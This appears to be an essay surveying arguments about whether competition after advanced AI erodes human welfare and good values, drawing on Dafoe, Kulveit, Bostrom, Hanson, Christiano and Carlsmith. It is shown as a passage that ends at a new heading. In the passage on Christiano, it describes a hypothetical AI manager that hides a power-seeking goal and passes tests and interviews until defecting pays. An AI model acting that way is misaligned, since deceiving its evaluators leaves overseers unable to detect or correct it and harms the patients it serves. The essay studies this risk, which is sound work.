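Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply this idea to the internal structure of states in *Anarchy as Architect*, an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean a world in which no authority stands above states, so each must ultimately rely on its own force.

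### From a useful machine to a worse society

*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records an argument that MacInnes presented at a workshop in July 2025. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Over time, competition therefore selects for institutions that make a society strong rather than those that improve welfare. A new technology can change which institutions are strongest. If competition is fierce enough, even a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

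Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The first two steps are close to platitudes, since few people would deny that serfdom or schooling affects both how people live and how well a country fights. The conclusion also requires that the institutions that make a state strong sometimes make its people miserable, and that states that compete badly disappear or change.

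The cotton gin, a 1790s machine that removes seeds from cotton, shows how a harmless-looking technology can strengthen a terrible institution. It made cotton much more profitable in the American South, where planters relied on slave labour. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. But the competition here was mainly between planters, not states. When the South went to war in 1861, it lost to a North that had more people, factories and railways.

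### How states lose

A state that falls behind its rivals can be conquered, collapse, or survive by copying a stronger one. In early modern Europe, territorial states with a single ruler and fixed borders competed with city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that the territorial states had an advantage because they were better at organising their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and at waging war. Standard weights and measures also help ordinary people, so selection for strength can favour institutions that benefit them.

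How the winners spread matters a great deal. In *State power and conflict driven evolution*, Modica and Levine point out that models in which people move freely between societies tend to have efficient outcomes, because people go where incomes are high and badly run societies lose their population. But they argue that institutions have not historically succeeded by attracting willing migrants.

Conquest, by contrast, can favor states that people would leave if they could. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models societies that fight one another, with the more powerful ones at an advantage. If outsiders have little influence, one state tends to dominate the rest. In a simple example, the dominant state has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare, but it wins because it is good at turning people's work into power.

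However, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that almost no states were eliminated by force after 1945. With about 200 countries and so few eliminated, this kind of selection must now be slow, and luck can easily outweigh its effects.

States can change faster by copying their rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* finds in two centuries of data that countries adopted new technologies sooner when power was spread among more of them, apparently because they feared attack or coercion. A government may therefore adopt a technology it doesn't want. But the study covers only technologies, and a rival's political system is much harder to copy than its railways.

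### The spread of farming

Farming is the classic example of a technology that made societies stronger but, as Dafoe notes, did not clearly make their members better off.

Suppose 100 foragers live in a valley, with as many births as deaths, and 100 farmers settle nearby. The farmers have a poorer diet and catch more diseases, but they stay in one place, wean their babies on porridge and have children closer together. If their numbers grow by 0.5% a year, there are about 1,200 of them after 500 years. They need more land, and the foragers have to join them, fight them or move somewhere worse.

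This result doesn't require anyone in the valley to want it. Each farming family only plants enough to feed its own children. The farmers can't easily go back, because farming has increased the population to 1,200 and foraging in the valley would feed only a fraction of them.

The evidence for the population growth is good. Cemeteries from early farming villages tend to contain a larger share of children and teenagers than those of foragers, which suggests a higher birth rate. A similar change is visible among the Agta, a people in the Philippines, some of whom have recently settled and begun farming. Abigail Page and her colleagues reported in 2016 that the settled Agta had more disease and more child deaths, but mothers still had more surviving children.

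Ancient DNA also shows that farmers displaced foragers across much of Europe. Britain's first farmers were descended mostly from people who had spread from what is now Turkey, and had little ancestry from the foragers already living in Britain. In Turkey, local foragers seem to have taken up farming themselves, so displacement was not the only way farming spread.

The evidence on health is more open to dispute. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from many regions, and most found more signs of infection or poor nutrition after people began farming. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues compared the height of 167 ancient Europeans with the height their genes predicted. By this measure, early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the people before them.

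But James Wood and three co-authors pointed out in 1992 that a disease leaves marks on a skeleton only if the person survives it for a while, so a cemetery full of damaged bones may contain people who were tough enough to live with an illness that killed others quickly. This weakens the case for a decline in health, though it doesn't explain the difference in height as easily. Bones also don't show whether farmers valued other things, such as having more children.

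States appeared thousands of years after farming began, so the spread of the first farmers shows selection among small communities. But farming may have affected the kind of state that followed. Grain ripens at a predictable time and stores well, so a ruler's men can find it, measure it and take it, whereas a cassava root can stay in the ground until its owner wants it. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found in 2022 that hierarchies were more likely to develop where cereals grew much better than roots and tubers, not simply where land was productive. If they are right, crops that were easy to seize helped rulers who lived off other people's work.

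### Two centuries of progress

Military and technological competition continued after the spread of farming, yet people now live much longer than their ancestors did, and most are much freer. Average life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800 and is now over 70. Many countries have abolished slavery and given every adult a vote. These improvements came during two centuries of intense rivalry, which is surprising if rivalry selects for states that treat people badly.

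Dafoe says people who make this objection usually also think history depends on the intentions of key decision-makers, such as the founders of the United States. But the objection doesn't depend on wise founders, because rivalry sometimes pushed governments to treat people better. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, Prussia began to abolish serfdom and let commoners become officers. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider racial segregation in the context of the worldwide struggle with tyranny, because segregation was embarrassing the country abroad.

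There is also a theoretical reason to expect free societies to be strong. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a continuing contest between a state and its citizens. In the model, a state becomes most capable when it has to keep competing with its citizens. A despotic state that dominates them faces little resistance, so it has less need to build an effective government.

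Dafoe replies that progress may have depended on temporary conditions. Industrial machines made workers more productive, and later economies needed people who were educated and free to use their education, so national wealth and power came to depend on such citizens and their willingness to support the government. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, similarly connects the birth of mass politics with changes in employment and higher living standards, and notes that military technologies have repeatedly shifted the balance of power between states and citizens.

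AI could end this dependence if it replaces more human work than it assists. It could also remove a check on rulers, who have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Dafoe gives the example of an officer who objects to shooting civilians. A commander with autonomous weapons could give the order without going through the officer.

A simple example shows how a technology could reverse the advantage. Suppose an open state spends 40 per citizen on services such as schools and health care, and each citizen produces 100. A harsh state spends only 10, but its frightened and poorly educated citizens produce only 50. Both states spend the rest on power. Then AI arrives and produces 200 per citizen in either state, while human work becomes worth very little.

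| Per citizen | Open state | Harsh state |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: human output | 100 | 50 |
| Spending on citizens | 40 | 10 |
| Left for power | 60 | 40 |
| After AI: machine output plus human output | 200 + 10 | 200 + 5 |
| Spending on citizens | 40 | 10 |
| Left for power | 170 | 195 |

The harsh state is now stronger, though neither government has changed its policies. Both states are much richer, and the open state could easily afford to treat its people better than before. It is at a disadvantage only because its rival spends less on its own people.

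Growth can shrink the open state's disadvantage. If AI produced 2,000 per citizen instead of 200, and spending on citizens stayed the same, the open state would have 1,970 left for power and the harsh state 1,995, a difference of about 1%. But citizens may expect to share in the growth. If the open state always spent 20% of its output on them and the harsh state 2%, the open state would stay about 18% behind however rich both became. Whether that would be enough to lose a contest between states depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning.

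The example also assumes that freedom is useful only because it makes workers productive. Free societies may have other advantages, such as critics who can point out a leader's mistakes and courts that protect investors. AI advisers might give a dictator some of the same benefits, though an adviser is easier to ignore than an election. Acemoglu and Robinson's result is less reassuring, because it requires citizens strong enough to push back. If AI makes them too weak to do that, the state no longer faces the competition that made it capable.

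Rivalry is not to blame for every harsh government. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the well-known theory that wars made rulers extract more from their subjects, arguing that leaders try to get as much as they can whether or not foreign rivals threaten them. If so, AI could lead a ruler to neglect the population even without foreign competition, and that would not be value erosion.

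I think Dafoe's reply refutes the claim that competition reliably makes life better, but doesn't show that competition will make it worse. Von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams* that modern democracy is a historical exception produced by unusual conditions that may not last. Two centuries is a short record for predicting what happens when those conditions change. It is also weak evidence for Dafoe's explanation, because medicine, trade and political movements changed over the same period.

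### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning from states to the economy and culture. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves gradually and no AI system plots to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why societies currently give people much of what they want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work. People influence this system deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but they also influence it because it can't run without them. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

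In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people the spending power that makes companies respond to what they want, and strikes would achieve little. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

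Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the replacement of people by AI. A company that insists on close human supervision loses to one that lets AI make faster decisions. AI systems are also easy to copy, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers don't have to give an AI a pension or a minimum wage. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist this pressure to lose their place to those who don't.

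In a mild outcome, people might become richer but lose influence as more of the economy serves AI systems. In a disastrous one, AI operations could outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the most brutal societies of the past depended on human beings and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. A society run by AI might survive without meeting those needs.

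One reply is that people could own the machines. Someone with shares in AI companies can still buy coffee after losing a job, and a government can tax the companies to give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but think people could still lose their influence over economic decisions. This reply also depends on the state continuing to protect ownership and tax the rich for the benefit of people it no longer needs.

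Another reply is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see what was happening and organise against it. This seems plausible while elections still work, but advice is much less useful to people who have already lost the means to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI faithful to its designer's intentions would not be enough, because a company's faithful AI could still help that company replace its workers.

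Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of what happens when a government doesn't need taxes from its citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its citizens. However, Norway still needs its people to run the country, and AI might remove that need too.

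*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes two opposite risks from AI. Governments could gain the means to watch and control everyone, or they could fall so far behind other users of AI that they lose their legitimacy. A state too weak to oppress people may also be unable to protect them from a company or a criminal gang.

### Can two rival states stay decent?

At the July 2025 workshop, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI disputed MacInnes's conclusion. He argued that competition between states can have an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

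Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful players survive or attract imitators. Ordinary game theory studies what a calculating player would choose. In the evolutionary version, a strategy can last if a different one can't start to spread among the players using it.

The number of states can matter, as an example of my own, not Patell's, illustrates. Suppose two decent states each have a strength of 100, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker is at least a third stronger than the defender. Either state can become 20% stronger by spending less on its citizens and more on its army, but a strength of 120 is not enough to conquer a state with 100. A decent state can therefore survive next to a harsh one, and neither government has to mistreat its people to stay safe.

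Suppose there is also a third state, with a strength of 80. It is safe while the two larger states remain decent, because 100 is only 25% more than 80. But if one of them squeezes its people, its strength rises to 120, which is 50% more than 80, and it can conquer the small state. Even if it then stops squeezing, its combined strength is 180, enough to conquer the other large state too. The small state can protect itself by squeezing its own people, which raises its strength to 96. The presence of a weaker state therefore gives the larger states a reason to be harsh, and the weaker state may have to become harsh first.

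Whether two states are safe from each other depends on how much strength a government gains by squeezing its people. Suppose AI raises that gain from 20% to 40%. A harsh state with a strength of 140 can now conquer a decent one with a strength of 100. The decent state can survive only if it sees the danger and responds before the attack. If each state knows the other will respond in time, neither gains by squeezing first, and both can keep treating their citizens well.

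They could also get stuck in a much worse equilibrium. Once both are harsh, a government that starts treating its people well again falls to 100 while its rival stays at 140, so neither can safely change alone. A decent equilibrium can therefore exist without states reaching it. Whether they do depends partly on where they start and how well they can watch each other.

The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, so a model with two states is partly realistic. But it leaves out other countries that have armies, chip factories and nuclear weapons, and either power could gain from dominating some of them. Nuclear weapons could make decent states safer than in the example by making conquest too dangerous even for a much stronger attacker. But a sudden lead in AI could make them less safe, especially if the leading state could hide it until its rival had no time to respond.

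David Duvenaud, who organised the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive the arrival of AGI. He said the best available plan was basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The organisers of a third workshop, in May 2026, were still asking how political systems could adapt once people were no longer necessary, according to *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*.

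## Whether agents with good values can keep up

People whose work is no longer needed might keep some influence by owning machines that compete on their behalf. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the example of parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, but the parents' love for their children determines what the work is for. Similarly, someone who couldn't beat an AI at any job could use her own AI to earn money, then spend it on whatever she values.

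This helps only if AIs working for good ends can compete with AIs working for other ends. Carlsmith separates this question from the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goal its owner chose. Even if engineers solved that problem completely, he thinks that pursuing some values, such as leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering, might itself be a handicap.

### Outsourcing and overwork

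*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which technology keeps improving while competition removes everything people care about. Both involve *uploads*, detailed computer copies of particular people's brains that would think and remember as the original people did.

Suppose an upload works as an accountant. She can rent a program that does arithmetic faster than she can, then one that writes better letters, and finally one that studies her goals and makes her decisions. Each change makes her more productive. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose business to those who outsource it, whom Bostrom calls "mindless outsourcers". In the end, society may be rich and clever but consist of specialised modules trading with one another. None of the modules would be conscious, so nobody would benefit from the wealth.

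This could happen only if a human-like mind is not the most efficient way to combine abilities. Bostrom accepts that it might be the most efficient, since a module for language may have to fit closely with a module for planning. But he sees no strong reason to count on that, because human minds suit brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect directly to other brains.

In the other future, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have no time for jokes, friendship, music or sport. An upload who rests one day in seven does about 14% less work than an identical one who never rests. If that difference decides who can afford more copies, the uploads who rest become rarer, like the shopkeepers who wanted Sundays off.

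One objection is that evolution produced music and jokes, so they presumably helped people compete. A peacock's tail shows that he is fit enough to carry it, and a good joke may similarly show off a good brain. Bostrom replies that much of this display helps animals attract mates, which uploads would not need. He adds that an upload could prove its abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect it, and that some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

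### Why the present may be an exception

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a love of their children, not a wish to maximise their descendants. Bostrom calls this an *evolutionary disequilibrium*. Human desires have not adapted to contraception, and people can do many things that don't help them reproduce. He expects people would come to want more children if technology stood still for long enough. Culture might bring about this change faster than genes. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, had an average of nine children per woman in the figures he cites.

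This disequilibrium also helps explain why people have become richer. Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population, and human populations grow slowly because children take many years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose the economy doubles every year, far faster than any country's does today, but the number of uploads doubles every month. After a year, the economy is twice as large but there are 4,096 times as many uploads, so average income has fallen to 1/2,048 of what it was. Copying would slow down only when a new copy could barely pay for the computer it ran on.

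The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 1994 and developed it in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". If an em lawyer earns more than it costs to run her, somebody can profit by making another copy, and the copying continues until her wage falls to roughly the running cost. Employers copy the best workers, so most ems are copies of a few exceptionally productive people.

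Hanson's future is less bleak than Bostrom's. His ems don't go hungry or fall ill, and they can afford pleasant virtual surroundings. Many enjoy their work, since people who enjoy work tend to be good at it. But his argument explains why costly values would be hard to keep. An em who insisted on long holidays would need a wage above the cost of running it, and competition would push wages down to that cost. A limit on copying could keep wages higher, but only if everyone had to obey it.

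Bostrom argued that past progress is a poor reason to expect evolution to lead to a good future. He did not predict that any of this would happen.

### Richer, but with a smaller share

A small difference in growth rates can matter a great deal over a few centuries. Suppose agents with good values own 99 units of wealth and ruthless agents own 1. The good agents spend part of their income on music, holidays and helping the weak, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. The ruthless agents reinvest nearly everything, so theirs grows by 3%.

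| Year | Good agents' wealth | Ruthless agents' wealth | Good agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 269 | 20 | 93% |
| 230 | 987 | 992 | 50% |
| 300 | 1,988 | 8,103 | 20% |
| 400 | 5,405 | 162,755 | 3% |

With continuous growth, the good agents' share after t years is 99/(99 + e^(0.02t)). It reaches half when e^(0.02t) equals 99, which takes about 230 years. By then the good agents are ten times as rich as when they started.

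A one-off cost does much less damage. If the good agents lost a tenth of their wealth at the start but then grew as fast as their rivals, they would keep 98.9% of all wealth indefinitely. So it matters whether good values cost agents wealth once or slow their growth every year.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the usual biological sense, the losers run out of resources and die out. In the second sense, the losers survive, perhaps in the same numbers, but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as in the table. He considers this a disaster too, because the winners use up space, sunlight and matter that the losers would have put to better use.

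Whether falling behind is a disaster depends on where the winners' wealth comes from. If ruthless agents build factories that nobody else would have built, the good agents may lose nothing, and Bostrom accepts that they could even gain. But some resources are limited. If the world could support only 1,000 units of wealth, the two groups in the table would reach that limit after about 190 years. After that, each group could grow only if the other shrank. Falling behind can also hurt people whose incomes are rising. Someone who earns twice as much as before may still lose her home if rival bidders earn ten times as much.

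People who value good lives can of course pay for them. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

- Powerful ruthless agents may steal from the others, or persuade governments to change the law in their favour.
- The good agents, or their descendants, may stop caring about the same things.
- A million people may all want good lives to continue into the distant future, but each has little effect alone and may leave the cost to the rest.

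But even a war over resources would not necessarily wipe out the good agents. Unlike animals competing for food, intelligent agents can sign treaties, and there is no reason to expect all the good ones to be on one side and all the ruthless ones on the other. If agents could commit permanently to an alliance, some good ones might join the winning side and secure a lasting place in it. Bostrom would rather reach that security without a war, through a single world authority he calls a singleton.

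### Growth for its own sake

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson applied selection to space colonisation. Colonists who reach a new star system can settle and enjoy it, or use nearly all its resources to launch more and faster ships. Settling may give them better lives, but whoever launches first gets the next system. After many rounds, nearly everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who launched early and fast, whatever most colonists originally wanted. Because nobody owns the empty systems ahead, colonists have no reason to hold back, and they may spend much of what they find on fuel.

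Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar process that doesn't require spaceships or uploads. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* discusses "greedy" patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as corrupt officials or companies obsessed with growth. Unless something suppresses them, these patterns can come to dominate the system they are part of.

Suppose a hospital group tests a thousand AI managers and gives the largest budgets to those with the best results. Most of them try to help patients. One wants only a larger budget, but it works just as hard for patients because good results will earn it that budget, so the test can't identify it. If the group adds an interview to check for good intentions, this manager has the same incentive to do well in it. It will start neglecting patients only when it can gain more by doing so. Christiano is most worried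 that many such systems might do this at once, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, when people depend on them too much to recover.

He doesn't know how common this behaviour would be. Many different goals give an AI a reason to seek influence, so training could easily produce AIs that seek it. But training changes AIs gradually, and may teach them the intended behaviour before they are capable enough to fake it. Much depends on whether the people or programs checking an AI understand it better than it understands the checks.

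Some goals may also spread because they are easier to measure. A police force can learn by trial and error how to reduce the number of reported crimes. Learning to reduce unreported crimes this way is much harder, and discouraging people from reporting crimes lowers only the number of reported ones.

### Compete now, enjoy later

The good agents in the table grew slowly because they kept spending. If they had reinvested as much as their rivals for 230 years, they would still have 99% of all wealth. They would own about 98,000 units instead of 987, which they could then start spending on good lives.

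Christiano had made the general argument six years earlier, in *Why might the future be good* (2013). Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather resources and defend herself as someone who wants to fill it with copies of herself, so selection need not favour selfishness. He wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience", because people who care most about the distant future will do most to influence it.

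History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals mostly follow drives instead of planning far ahead, so the ones that spread are those whose drives happen to help them spread. Parents also can't choose their children's values, and the founder of a charity can't fully control what later staff care about. Christiano hoped that machines could overcome both limits by planning over very long periods and passing on their values accurately.

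*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave its name to the central idea, that a group of people can always copy whatever an equally powerful AI does to gain influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with unwelcome goals controls 1%. The people could form 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI, and each group could copy its strategy. By symmetry, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99%. The influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

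Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true, and listed 11 ways it could fail. But he thought it was close enough to the truth to be a sensible starting point. He also pointed out that a large majority may be able to stop a dangerous minority instead of having to copy it.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term future, had applied this reasoning to Hanson's space race in 2012. He imagined a contest between "Eudaimonians", who want to create happy lives, and "Locusts", who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can travel as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then begin creating happy lives. Their ships have to carry instructions for this, but these would add very little to the information already on board. He roughly estimated that the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion.

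Even that difference would matter if the race went on for ever, but it will end, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies ships can reach. Shulman also expected Eudaimonians to copy any wasteful method that increased the total they could eventually use, and to abandon it as the universe filled up. Hanson agreed that this could work, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

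### Rivals who don't want a truce

If everyone in the space race wants resources in order to use them, everyone has a reason to slow down and burn less of what they find as fuel. Like the two messaging companies, they would all gain from a pact. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

He thinks people often confuse this with a harder problem, in which a rival has an advantage that good agents can't copy. His example is a more extreme locust that values growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose that burning a star system gives a 50% chance of reaching another one first. A colonist who wants to use the systems declines, because she would lose one system to gain half a system on average. The locust accepts, because it has no other use for the system. If burning a system gained more than one on average, the good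 colonist would do it too, so the locust's advantage comes from burning systems when the average gain is smaller than the loss.

A pact to stop the waste doesn't help, because the locust enjoys what the others regard as waste. A locust that might lose a war could still agree to divide the territory, but it would burn its own share. If attack were easier than defence in space, good colonists would also have to match the weapons of a rival that likes building them.

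Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he chose the worst rival he could from all possible sets of values. Nobody has shown that such agents will ever exist. But he also thinks there may be a steady pressure in their direction, since anyone who begins to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage. And he lists several more ordinary reasons why good agents might be unable to copy their rivals:

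| Possible disadvantage | Example |
|---|---|
| They follow moral rules | A rival lies or steals when they won't |
| The winning method is itself bad | The strongest form of government is a tyranny |
| They have something fragile to protect | A rival threatens to release a plague |
| They care what their successors value | A rival expands without checking |
| Their values are harder to spread | A simple slogan wins more converts than a subtle principle |
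| They stop to reflect | A rival acts before asking whether its plan causes suffering |

Agents with bad values can have these disadvantages too. A ruthless AI may need power stations and chip factories that are as vulnerable as human bodies. Bad agents can also have rules that limit them, as when a cruel religion forbids its followers to use the best weapons. When an audience member raised this point, Carlsmith agreed that he had been free to pick whichever opponent suited his argument.

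Moral rules are the hardest of these for the optimists to deal with. "Compete now, enjoy later" suits someone who judges actions only by their eventual results. For someone who thinks it is wrong to enslave people, a plan to enslave them for 200 years and then create a kind society fails from the start. The same applies to values that people must act on continuously, such as a parent's love for a child, which can't be put off until the competition is over.

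### Keeping the same values for centuries

Patience is also pointless if whoever inherits the wealth wants something else. Checking that heirs share one's values may take time, and the delay can compound. Suppose one company carefully checks the values of each new AI before giving it any authority, and so takes 12 months to double in size. A rival that skips most of the checks doubles every 11 months. If they start at the same size, the rival is about 3.5 times as large after 20 years and about 545 times as large after a century. The rival's AIs may have abandoned its original goals by then, but the careful company is still far smaller.

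Shulman expected such changes to be rare because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any errors. Bostrom had made the same point, but noted that an exact copy of a mind can still change as it learns, gains abilities or combines with other systems. Preventing every such change might require a society in which nobody could experiment, which he considered undesirable in itself. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, similarly concludes that agents have a strong reason to preserve their goals but that doing so seems very difficult.

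A commenter on Christiano's 2013 essay worried that the first machines able to keep their values stable would be too inefficient to survive against machines that couldn't. Christiano replied that he expected people to manage the transition, but put the probability at more than 50% rather than 90%. He conceded that human values could change in important ways in the meantime.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, raised a related problem in the comments on the 2019 essay. An AI that respects its owner's wishes may have to go along with her mistakes. She may reject a brilliant plan because she can't understand it, while a rival AI without an owner could carry out such a plan without anyone's approval. Christiano answered that she wouldn't need to approve each plan. She could tell her AI to gather influence for her to use later and to make sure she stayed in control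 of it. That would remove much of the delay, but she would have to trust the AI with nearly everything in the meantime.

### Patient egoists

Selfish people can be patient too. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists may survive, but expects them to remain a minority. Companies, armies and rich families already plan carefully for the future. Someone who hopes to live for a billion years has as much reason to care about the distant future as an altruist does.

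Christiano's argument shows that patient people do better than impatient ones, but not that altruists will be the patient ones. He expected them to be, because most of what people want for themselves concerns the near future, so their preferences about the distant future are mostly moral. A much longer human lifespan would weaken this second argument.

Tomasik also doubts that extreme patience brings much extra power. An investor who saves for 50 years will usually end up richer than one who saves for five. But someone thinking a million years ahead doesn't obviously have a better way to win an election or run a company than someone thinking 20 years ahead.

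Much of today's kindness comes from emotions rather than long-term plans to help as many people as possible. People give money to a stranger, for example, because they feel sorry for him. Tomasik expects competition to eliminate some of these emotions, and the altruists who remained might mostly be careful strategists.

He is cautious about his conclusion, since clever arguments about the distant future often support opposite conclusions. His default guess is that the balance of power between selfish and altruistic people will stay roughly as it is among today's elites. If he is right, competition would not eliminate good values, but it would not lead to the altruistic future Christiano expected either.

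### Competition as a source of kindness

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes that competition and good values are opposed. In a talk at a workshop in December 2025, he pointed out that human values came from fierce competition. Groups whose members help each other usually defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. If competition produced those feelings in humans, it might produce something similar among AIs.

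He also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. A great many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in fairly uniform water. One reason is that when a species becomes very successful, other species benefit more from evolving to eat it, infect it or defend themselves against it. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. Something similar might stop any single type of AI from replacing all the others.

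However, cooperation depends on circumstances. As with the messaging companies' pact, partners are less tempted to cheat when they will deal with each other again and can detect cheating. Millidge's conditions for kind values to evolve include roughly equal power, gains from working together, and memories of how others behaved.

AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could live for a very long time, remember all their past dealings and perhaps inspect each other's thoughts. But Millidge acknowledges that the gaps in power between AIs could be enormous. An AI that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it might also have no need for a general habit of honesty.

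Tomasik expects cooperation among the powerful to survive and perhaps increase, because it helps all of them. He is much less confident that compassion for those with nothing to offer in return will survive. People cooperate on a vast scale to raise, transport and sell chickens, and the chickens gain very little from it. Humans who could no longer work, fight or vote effectively might be in a similar position among cooperative AIs.

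Carlsmith thinks a highly competitive world could still contain some of what people value. Even "locusts", agents that care only about spreading, would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, that world would also contain a lot of consciousness. He is less hopeful about joy and kindness. He also thinks nobody should simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly be terrible.

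### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Both sides accept that selection favours whatever helps agents gain resources. They disagree about what agents have to give up to gain them.

| Assumption | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can pass on their values cheaply and accurately | Good agents can expand as fast as others | Careful agents fall further behind each year |
| Good agents can wait before acting on their values | They compete now and enjoy the results later | Some of what they value is lost at once |
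| The contest eventually ends, or makes its winners secure | They can stop competing and start spending | "Later" never comes |
| Helping others continues to pay | Competition supports kindness | It supports kindness only among the powerful |

The third assumption is less certain on Earth than in Shulman's universe. His colonists can stop because there are no more galaxies to reach, but a country or company rarely gets such a clear signal. If it starts spending on good lives while a rival is still growing, its share begins to fall, as in the first line of the growth table. Bostrom adds that agents who see this coming may give up what they value long before any rival has beaten them.

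The growth example also shows why the starting position matters. Good agents who start with 99% of all wealth have more than two centuries before they fall to half, and they could use that time to agree on rules or restrain the ruthless minority. If they started with 60%, they would have only about 20 years.

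## How bad values could become permanent, and what could prevent it

A group that loses ground to ruthless rivals may later win it back, because conditions change and selection favours whatever works at the time. In the earlier growth example, ruthless agents took 230 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. If a new technology had removed their advantage after 50 years, they would have reached only 2.7%.

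Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that rapid technological change helps explain why modern societies keep so many practices that seem to hold them back. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels makes workers ill. New technology changes what works before competition can eliminate such practices. Many people also live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency.

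Assadi warns that this may not last. Technology may eventually stop improving, and once growth reaches its limits, a rising population could push incomes back towards subsistence, as in Hanson's scenario of ems.

### Two routes to permanence

Suppose technology has stopped changing, and the most competitive companies are those whose workers never rest. A company that gives its staff a day off loses business and closes. The same thing happens a thousand years later, because nobody has invented anything that would change the result. This stable equilibrium could last indefinitely, even if nobody likes it or tries to protect it.

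Competition can make bad values permanent only if one way of doing things keeps winning. Carlsmith points out that competition can go in loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A world without new technology might then keep changing for ever, though it could still be moving between several bad arrangements.

Values could also become permanent if one competitor wins. Suppose a company gives up one principle after another while racing to build the most powerful AI. The employees who minded most leave, and their replacements never knew the company when it still held those principles. The company then wins by a large enough margin to end the race and make rules for everyone. It is free to choose any future it likes, but it will base that choice on whatever values it still has after the race.

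These two kinds of permanence have different weaknesses. A new technology could upset the equilibrium by changing which companies succeed. The winner's rules could survive a new technology because no rival is left to exploit it, but they last only as long as someone enforces them.

Future governments might also have more reason than today's to prevent change, because they may expect little benefit from it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and the long-term future, suggests in *Weak point in "most important century"* that advanced technology would give governments much more control while leaving less room for further improvement.

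### How AI could preserve a regime

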